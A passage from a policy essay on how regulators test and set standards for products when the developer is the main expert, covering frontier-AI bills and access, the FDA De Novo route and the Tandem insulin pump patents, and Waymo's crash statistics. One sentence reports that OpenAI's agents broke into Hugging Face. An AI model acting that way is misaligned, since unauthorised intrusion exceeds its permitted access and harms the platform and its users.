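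In the United States, compulsory access is still a proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Auditors would therefore get access through the developer's legal duty to be audited. Such a duty is useful, but it differs from a government's right to run its own tests, because officials would depend on what the auditor looked for and reported.

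The bill has moved slowly. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing models and to have a committee consider the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

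The chief executives of three leading developers have proposed rules, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared in July. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it was set up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews and could later make them compulsory. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries, and use access to models and markets to make them comply. Axios noted the fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to satisfy them.

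Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, was more cautious than Amodei's July plan. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

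The court requirement would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also reverse the burden of proof that applies to medical devices. The FDA can refuse a device because its maker has not provided enough evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, and a sole developer would hold most of the evidence. The power to block a model is therefore of little use without an earlier right to test it.

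Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further, calling for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals would apply to models before release, when the EU's powers are weakest, but they come from one executive and no regulator can enforce them.

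### Testing without legal power

A regulator with no power to compel access can still negotiate for it. It should do so before it needs a particular model, and get a written agreement on which versions it will receive, how long it will have them, what it may publish and what happens if another government objects. The agreement would make a refusal more visible, but the firm could still withdraw. AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. There is no public evidence that the findings led to that decision, but a tester that knows the firm can withdraw has reason to worry about how the firm will react to its next report.

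A firm that gives access voluntarily can also choose who receives it. On the day Jones reported AISI's exclusion, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic chose that institute itself, though the institute may be capable and independent.

A regulator can also rely on a friendly government's tests. European agencies could read AISI's published evaluation of Mythos Preview in April, and AISI and CAISI worked together on the Chinese model Kimi K3. This makes the regulator less dependent on the firm but dependent on the other government's priorities. American reviewers are mainly interested in American systems, and the June order lets them share their classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A foreign regulator may therefore learn that a model passed but not which tests the reviewers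 ran.

A regulator is most independent when it tests models that anyone can obtain. It can download an open-weight model without permission and buy access to a closed model that is on general sale. AISI would have learned something this way even about Mythos 5.1, because the publicly available Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. But Fable blocks some of the most sensitive work, so testing it would show only the minimum that Mythos could do. The regulator would also be testing after release, when any harm may already have begun.

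Governments are also customers, and they can refuse to buy a model that outsiders have not tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something close to this for AI used in critical infrastructure, with AISI helping to set testing requirements and the UK's accreditation service certifying the firms that carry out the tests. Buying power works best when there are several suppliers. If only one firm has the capability, the government may need the product more than the firm needs the contract, and officials who have come to rely on a model may not want to hear that it is unsafe.

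Finally, a government can use a power that legislators wrote for another purpose, as the US did with export controls. This is the quickest way to make a firm cooperate, but the regulator loses its independence from politics. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials had acted out of concern for safety or to hurt a company they disliked. If an evaluator gets access because the government threatened to use such a power, people will have the same doubt about its findings.

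For most regulators without legal powers, the best approach is probably to test public models routinely and negotiate for earlier access where they can. They should also publish a short notice for each major release, stating whether they received the model, which version it was and how many days they had it. The notice would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets. It would also let customers and legislators see when a firm had skipped a review.

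## Writing the first standard when the applicant is the main expert

Once a regulator can test a product, it needs a standard to test it against. With a new technology, the firm asking for permission may be the only organisation that knows which faults are likely and which precautions work. The FDA has dealt with this problem several hundred times through its De Novo route. The maker of a new kind of medical device drafts safety requirements for that kind of device, and the FDA decides what to adopt. Every later maker must meet the same requirements.

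### How the FDA creates a new device type

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. All devices must meet general controls, such as proper labelling. Class II devices, which pose a moderate risk, must also meet special controls that the FDA writes for their specific type of device. For instance, an external pacemaker may not deliver pulses of more than 200 milliamps. Most class III devices need full premarket approval, which may involve costly clinical trials.

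Most makers avoid full approval by filing a 510(k) notification to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. A device with no predicate starts in class III, so its maker uses the De Novo route to ask for class I or II.

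The FDA strongly recommends a meeting before the firm applies. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021), the firm should bring a list of the risks and a proposed control for each, and officials can tell it which controls and evidence they are likely to want. eCFR's *De Novo Classification* (2021), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the formal request to include an "initial draft proposal" for the special controls and explain why they would make the device reasonably safe and effective. The firm must also list any published reports on the device's safety, including unfavourable ones.

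FDA officials can inspect the firm's facilities and ask for a sample of the device. But when the FDA (2021) issued the current rule, it acknowledged that it often relies on the maker's own descriptions and tests. The legal deadline for deciding a De Novo request is 120 days, but Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, found that decisions took 338 days on average across 374 requests made between 1997 and 2023. A 510(k) took about 150 days and full approval about 399.

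If the FDA grants the request, the firm can start selling immediately. The FDA's order creates a new device type with its own special controls and makes the firm's device the first predicate. Another firm can then use the quicker 510(k) route, but a device that does not meet the special controls falls into class III. The FDA must announce the controls within 30 days and also publishes a summary of the evidence. Neither document has to show what the firm first proposed, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it the FDA changed.

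### Why the FDA asks the applicant

The FDA asks for a draft partly because the law provides for one. In its 2021 rule, the FDA cited the statute on De Novo requests as the basis for the recommended class and the proposed controls.

There is also a practical reason to start with the firm that built the device, which is that it has usually done the most testing. The legal scholars Aboy and Sherkow illustrate this with the pacemaker limit in *IP and FDA Regulation of De Novo Medical Devices*. Nobody can know without thorough testing whether the safe limit for a new type of pacemaker is 200, 250 or 350 milliamps.

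One option is for the FDA to wait until it knows more. A commenter on the rule suggested granting requests first and writing the special controls later. The FDA refused because as soon as it grants a request, the device can go on sale and rivals can use it as a predicate. Another commenter wanted to bar rivals from using it this way for several years, which would have protected patients from hasty copies and rewarded the inventor. The FDA replied that the law doesn't provide for a waiting period.

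These are good reasons to ask the firm for a draft, but they don't help the FDA recognise a control that mainly protects the firm.

### When the firm has patented the controls

Aboy and Sherkow argue that the first firm can propose special controls that it has also patented. A second firm must then describe its own device to the FDA, often with engineering drawings and details of its software. If it says its technology is the same as the first firm's, it may be admitting that it infringes the patents. If it says its technology is different, it must show that the device performs in the same way, and the patents may cover that performance too. Otherwise it must concede that the device is not equivalent and give up the 510(k) route.

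One example is the t:slim X2, an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care. Earlier pumps worked either alone or as part of one fixed system, but this one could take commands from other companies' devices and software. The FDA received Tandem's request in October 2018 and granted it 108 days later, on 14 February 2019. The agency called the new type an "alternate controller enabled infusion pump".

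FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lists 11 risks and the measures that address them. The pump must pair securely with other devices, exchange data with them reliably, and share information such as its battery level. It must keep a record of doses, commands and alarms. The maker must also have a detailed procedure for sharing the pump's interface specification with connected devices.

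Tandem owned more than fifty patents on its pump technology. One covered a method of delivering a dose through "a remote consumer electronic device", such as a phone. Another covered a system in which a controller communicates with the pump, and a third, ways of infusing insulin with a programmed controller. Aboy and Sherkow thought that almost any pump that met the special controls would at least arguably infringe Tandem's patents.

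They also raise two problems with designing around the first firm's technology. Copyright may protect its software even where patents do not, and a radical redesign exposes the second firm to lawsuits if patients are hurt. The copyright problem seems less serious when a standard specifies what the software must do, because the second firm can write its own code.

### Whether rivals were shut out

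Aboy and Sherkow knew of one company that had followed Tandem. Insulet applied for clearance of its Omnipod DASH pump on 24 June 2019 and received it on 20 September, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The clearance came 218 days after the FDA classified Tandem's pump.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes Insulet's pump as disposable, stuck to the skin and controlled from a separate handheld device, whereas Tandem's was reusable and had a built-in touchscreen. The two also had different dose ranges and maximum speeds. Both used Bluetooth Low Energy, a common radio standard, but Insulet supplied its own tested communication software. The FDA still found the pumps substantially equivalent, so a later applicant can declare large differences in technology and still use the 510(k) route.

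However, Insulet had an advantage over a newcomer. The FDA had already cleared a pump with identical hardware and software, and Insulet was applying only to use that pump with other companies' devices. A firm that had to design its first pump without infringing Tandem's patents could have had a harder time.

The risk of admitting infringement also seems smaller than Aboy and Sherkow suggest. A product infringes a patent only if it contains every element of one of the patent's claims, or an equivalent of each element. Telling the FDA that two pumps are equally safe does not establish this, although the drawings in the application might help to. Even without special controls, Tandem could have sued a rival over a broad patent. The controls do, however, prevent the rival from avoiding the patent by leaving out the patented feature.

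More firms have followed since Aboy and Sherkow wrote. Innolitics' *QFG · Alternate Controller Enabled Insulin Infusion Pump*, a listing of FDA data, shows 28 clearances by mid-2026. Ten went to Tandem and 18 to seven other companies, including Medtronic, Roche, Beta Bionics and DEKA. Some were for new versions of the same pump. DEKA named Tandem's pump as its predicate, and Medtronic documented its 780G pump against the same controls on communication with other devices.

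Insulin pumps may have attracted more rivals than most devices do. The FDA published summaries of the evidence for 63 moderate-risk devices for treating patients that it classified through the De Novo route between 2011 and 2019. By March 2020, 16 of them had served as the basis for a competitor's device, and the median wait for the first competitor was 364 days. Patents or small markets may explain why some of the other 47 had no such competitor, and the newest devices had been on sale for only a few months.

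Counts of AI devices are less informative because they don't show how many firms followed an AI pioneer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 such devices had come through the 510(k) route and only 20 through De Novo, but a 510(k) device can rely on an old predicate that contains no AI.

Patents did not close the market that Tandem opened. But clearance records don't show which firms paid for licences or decided not to apply, so the FDA still has reason to follow Aboy and Sherkow's advice and be wary of controls that the applicant has patented.

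### Evidence as a barrier

The first firm can also make entry expensive by persuading the FDA that every later device needs a clinical study. Aboy and colleagues give the example of Apple's electrocardiogram app, which checks for an irregular heartbeat. Apple tested it on 602 people at five sites, and the special controls require clinical testing of later apps of this type. By 2023, the FDA had cleared five later products, three from Apple and one each from Samsung and Fitbit.

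This requirement probably protects patients, since an app that misses an irregular heartbeat could delay treatment. But only well-funded firms can easily meet it. Aboy and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for machine learning, where the firm with the most data could propose an accuracy level, or even a dataset size, that nobody else can match.

A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring a result and leaving the method open. It may have good reason to require an accurate app, but if a rival can reach the same accuracy with half the data, requiring a minimum amount of data only keeps the rival out. The regulator should also base the accuracy requirement on what patients need, which may be more or less than the first product achieved.

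### Design rules, performance thresholds and goals

The form of a standard determines when the regulator depends on the firm. Suppose an insulin pump loses contact with its controller. A design rule would specify the radio, the pairing method and the rate at which the pump must then deliver insulin. An inspector could check this without much expertise, but somebody first has to know that the design is safe. If only one firm has developed the technology, that firm will usually be the one that knows, and the design will be its own. Patents also do the most harm under a design rule, because a rival may have no lawful way to comply except by licensing the patented design.

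A performance threshold might instead require the pump to return to a safe rate within one minute in 99.9% of tests. Any design that achieves this would pass. The regulator needs to know what threshold is safe, but it can learn some of this from diabetes doctors rather than the firm, because they know how much harm a missed or doubled dose can do. It also needs a test that the firm can't tailor its product to pass.

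The third option is to set a goal and make the firm argue that it has met it. The FDA did this for lost contact, requiring that the pump "ensure that safe therapy is maintained" and giving a return to a preset rate as only one example of how. The FDA (2014) had already recommended that makers of infusion pumps submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California now requires one for driverless cars. A regulator needs little technical knowledge to write a goal but a great deal to judge the argument, so it still depends on the firm at that later stage.

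Tandem's special controls are mostly goals and required tests, with few numerical limits. For example, a pump must detect a blockage "within a clinically relevant timeframe", but the FDA did not define this in minutes. In Insulet's tests, a blockage during a five-unit dose could last 35 minutes before the alarm sounded. At the slowest continuous rate, it could last 80 hours, by which time the disposable pump would have expired.

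The controls also have no general limit on dosing errors. Insulet's pump delivered all 72 of the largest doses within 5% of the requested amount, but only 18% of the smallest doses, which were 0.05 units. The FDA accepted these results, perhaps because an error in a tiny dose adds or removes very little insulin.

The FDA did standardise how firms report accuracy. The label must show how many doses fell within a given range of the requested amount, and the FDA suggested suitable ranges. This lets doctors compare pumps, and it let the FDA do the same as soon as a second firm arrived. A regulator can write this kind of rule early because it doesn't yet need to know what a good result would be.

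For a sole developer, I would not rely on any one form throughout.

Goals suit hazards that nobody understands well yet, and thresholds suit hazards where outsiders know how much harm a failure causes. Rules that prescribe a design are safest when the design is already public, as with a published encryption standard.

### Firms writing their own rules in frontier AI

Regulators of frontier AI have mostly set goals and let developers decide much of what those goals mean. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from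 a single incident. The framework must also cover the developer's safeguards, security and use of outside evaluators.

SB 53 does not define what level of capability is too dangerous. Several leading developers had already published frameworks with their own thresholds, and the law made this a legal duty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so a developer that promises less has less risk of a penalty.

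The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives officials a larger role. Independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and held separate workshops with model providers. If developers of the most capable models sign the safety chapter, they must define levels of risk, say which they consider acceptable, and justify their choices to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the AI Act requires all developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the AI Office can challenge a developer for accepting too much risk as well as for breaking its commitments.

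Neither system lets the first developer bind its rivals as a De Novo applicant can. Each company writes its own framework, so a second company doesn't have to copy the first one's methods or license its patents. But two companies with equally dangerous models can set different limits. If only one company has a capability, officials also have no other framework to compare with that company's. They also lack the equivalent of the diabetes doctor who can say how large an error is harmful. No one has established, for example, what score on a hacking test would mean a catastrophe is likely.

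### Reducing the first firm's influence

An outside advisory panel can give a regulator expertise that does not come from the applicant. The FDA can already consult one on a De Novo request, and in 2021 it refused to restrict this to high-risk devices. Panel members do not need to have built the product. For example, security engineers, radio specialists and diabetes doctors could have judged most of the special controls for Tandem's pump.

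Regulators can also gather this expertise before anyone applies. JDRF's *FDA Approval Means More Choices for our T1D Community* describes a workshop that the diabetes charity held in April 2018, ten months before the FDA classified Tandem's pump. Regulators, legal experts and people from the diabetes community discussed the need for a pump that worked with other devices, and the technical and legal obstacles. A workshop like this concerns a type of product, so it doesn't have to reveal any firm's plans.

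Public comment is harder to arrange. The FDA treats a firm's secret plan to sell a device as confidential commercial information, so it may not disclose that a De Novo request exists until it grants the request, unless the firm has already disclosed it. The FDA could instead invite comments after granting the request, when the controls are already in force. Rivals would have an interest in weaker controls, but they could also point out a patented method or a cheaper test that works as well. The first firm has less reason to complain. Tandem's chief operating officer told Health Data Management that the special controls "set a new standard in our industry" and would make development more predictable.

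Comments would also need to come early. The Federal Register did not publish Tandem's special controls until February 2022, almost three years after they took effect. The 30-day deadline in the current rule should prevent such a delay.

Patents need a separate check, since the FDA's list of what a De Novo request must contain does not mention them. The FDA could require applicants to name any patents covering their proposed controls. It could then rewrite a control that demands a patented method when another method would be just as safe. If only the patented method is safe, the firm could promise to license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Companies commonly make this promise when their patents become part of an industry standard, as with Bluetooth, though they still argue about what price is fair. The FDA would probably need a new law to require a licence.

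An expiry date would force the regulator to reconsider a standard based on one design. But if the standard lapsed without a replacement, the product could stay on sale with no specific safety requirements, so the old version should remain in force until the regulator confirms or replaces it. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year. That may be too slow for AI capabilities that rivals can match within months, while a yearly review of every medical device type would take a lot of the FDA's time for little benefit.

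It makes more sense to review a device standard when a second firm applies. The FDA could have done this when Insulet applied in June 2019, four months after the Tandem decision. Officials could have compared a disposable pump with a reusable one and asked whether each control was necessary for both, and whether any merely described how Tandem's pump worked. Regulators should also consult firms that have not yet applied, because once a second firm is in the market, it has the same interest as the first in keeping a third out.

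## Judging safety from the firm's own data

Once a standard exists, the firm supplies most of the evidence that it meets the standard. Waymo is a good example of how much such evidence can prove, because its cars have driven most of the driverless miles and it publishes more about them than its rivals publish about their own cars. Even if everything Waymo reports is complete and honest, the regulator still has to decide how many miles are enough, which human drivers to compare the cars with, and which crashes to count.

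### How many miles are enough

Consider a car that has never crashed. If its true rate is r crashes per mile, and one crash does not make another more likely, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is:

chance of a clean record = e^(−r × n)

A clean record can't prove that r is zero, but it makes high values of r implausible. The usual cut-off is the rate at which the car would have had only a 5% chance of such a record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives r = 2.996 / n, so:

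95% upper limit on the crash rate ≈ 3 / n

California requires 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before a company can deploy ordinary driverless cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the statistical upper limit on its crash rate is 60 per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger calculated in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that human drivers in Waymo's cities had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles away from freeways. A car that crashed ten times as often as those drivers would still have about a one-in-eight chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

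The requirement is still a reasonable check on readiness, since a car that often stalls in traffic will probably do so within 50,000 miles. But meeting it proves little about crashes, especially in the first phase, when a safety driver can take over. A car would need to drive about 740,000 crash-free miles to bring the upper limit of its estimated crash rate down to the human rate.

Deaths are much rarer, so they take far more miles to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the paper as an argument for finding other measures of safety.

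Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet as deadly as the average would have a 5% chance of recording none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only borderline evidence that the fleet is safer than average.

The national rate may also be the wrong comparison. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected from Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. The California State Assembly reported in June that driverless-car companies had told the federal government of two deaths since 2021. If those deaths came from two separate crashes, both involving Waymo cars, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would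 have had two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. That result is encouraging, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on deaths, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. This seems about right. A billion miles would include about 11 deaths at the national rate, so five or fewer would be good evidence of an improvement. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and has withdrawn a claim that it was already reducing them. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation depends on the firm's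 assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted.

### What Waymo reports about injuries

CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argues that a few crashes can shift the apparent rates, and that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles. This is true of deaths and of conditions that Waymo has rarely met. Injuries on city streets are common enough to judge over fewer miles, since human drivers would have been in about a thousand injury crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

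Waymo's *Safety Impact* hub covers its driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It compares them with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in comparable conditions. Waymo bases the benchmark on state police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives extra weight to the areas where it drives most.

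The table shows the results. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

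These intervals account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. With 183 injury crashes, chance is a minor concern, so a regulator should focus mostly on the benchmark.

Waymo employees both designed the method and applied it. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. Several of them extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Both papers passed peer review. Waymo now applies the same methods to each new batch of data and publishes the files others need to repeat the calculation.

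### An outside analysis

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, January 2026) concluded that we don't know. The best outside evidence came six months later from Teoh and colleagues. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body supported by car insurers, funded their work.

The study covered crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that comparison was based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

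The 81% is close to Waymo's own 82%, but the two analyses used different crash rates. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo's figures are about two and a half times as high for both groups, so the ratio is nearly the same. This is reassuring, because a choice that favored Waymo in only one of the two rates would have made the percentages differ more.

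Waymo did not employ the researchers or pay for the study, but they relied on Waymo for the mileage and for written descriptions of the crashes. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for studies of this kind, and Waymo's hub quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Waymo could not have dictated the result, but these ties are a reason to want a second outside team to check it.

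Reliance on the company's descriptions may matter more. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions that driverless-car companies had filed. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Human experts may read the descriptions more carefully, but a regulator should still check them against damage records and video wherever it can.

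Jang, an independent researcher, compared the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. This comparison needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In rear-end crashes that met a severity threshold, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human-driven cars the two were equally common. These results agree with Waymo's own breakdown, which shows a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections but only a 48% reduction in rear-end crashes. Jang's method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

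### Which human drivers

Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because San Francisco's benchmark is higher.

Teoh and colleagues put the injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of the same rate. They used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises its estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. If the human rate were 1.27, Waymo's cars in San Francisco would have a rate 47% lower instead of 90% lower, although this comparison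 mixes two definitions of an injury crash.

Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a taxi in a city centre meets more hazards than a commuter in a suburb. But the weighting relies on a statistical model that Waymo chose, so a regulator should rerun it with other reasonable assumptions. Waymo (2025) introduced the weighting that March and also began counting injuries of unknown severity. It published both changes and an analysis of the second one's effect.

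The average driver may be the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A headline in Streetsblog NYC (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both positions are fair. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether Waymo's cars reduce injuries today, but a regulator deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable should ask what a careful driver would have done.

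Critics in New York proposed taxi and ride-hailing drivers as the benchmark because Waymo would replace them. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's cars nationwide had about a third as many injury crashes per mile as the city's for-hire vehicles. But Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was about one and a half times as high as theirs.

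The second finding is weak. It compares New York's streets with those of other cities, and serious crashes are so rare for Waymo that one or two could change the ratio considerably. The researchers later acknowledged "data discrepancies" in the city's figures for serious for-hire crashes, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. Miller (2026) rejected the claim outright in a transport newsletter, and City Journal observed that the report largely concedes that robotaxis are safer than typical drivers. The critics still chose a good benchmark. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi crashes and mileage that cover a wide range of outcomes, but regulators who license taxis could collect such data.

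### Which crashes to count

Driverless-car companies report a far larger share of their crashes than human drivers do. Until June 2025, federal rules required them to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

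Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The true share may differ from city to city, but underreporting can't account for most of the reduction. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction in those is also 82%.

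Teoh and colleagues instead removed the minor Waymo crashes. All three authors read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They recorded the answer that at least two of them gave, or discussed the case if no two agreed. The result depended heavily on these judgements. Counting all 372 crashes reported for Waymo's driverless cars would have made Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues counted the 64 that were certainly or possibly reportable, which made it 68% lower. Counting only the 25 certain ones would have made it 88% lower.

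They checked these judgements against signs in the federal records that police had been involved, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. Their percentages suggest it was slightly too low, because they imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes in the full sample, which covers several companies, and the authors had judged only 159 to be reportable. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed the same pattern, its reduction would be about 64%, so the conclusion would still hold.

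Another mistake is to compare Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo is right to use the vehicle rate as its benchmark, because the crash rate would overstate how often its cars crash relative to human drivers by about 70%.

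Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it excludes a crash in which a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other. A regulator should count these cases separately.

Finally, many driverless cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it. The airbag result is the better answer, because it shows a reduction similar to the one in injuries and doesn't depend on the number of passengers.

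### Roads, weather and software

The results apply only to Waymo's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company intends its cars to work. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. Human drivers usually crash less often per mile on freeways, so the city results cannot show how Waymo compares there. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) presented Waymo's human benchmarks for freeways before the company had enough miles to use them. Regulators should require firms to publish their benchmarks before their results, so that they can't choose benchmarks to suit those results.

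Koopman also objects that most of Waymo's miles come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo answers that neither its own data nor the human benchmark includes much snow, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how safe its cars are in snow. Some differences probably make Waymo look worse. About 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that doesn't adjust for time of day is harder for them to beat.

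Waymo's total also combines miles driven over several years with different software and hardware. Waymo argues that most of the miles are recent and that smaller groups give less certain results. It had driven 170.7 million miles in its four main areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so well over a third of all its miles date from 2026.

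But a bad update can go unnoticed in a large total. If new software doubled the injury rate over 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would stay at about 82%.

Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles for a regulator to check its software updates separately. The regulator would need about 13 million miles on a new version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubled injury rate. In early 2026, Waymo's whole fleet drove that far in about a month. The regulator should therefore ask for crashes and miles by software version, and use the long-run total only as context.

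### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are useful because Waymo doesn't decide when they are filed. People file them when they want compensation, whether or not anybody called the police. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, has studied these claims with Waymo twice. In the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, covering 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

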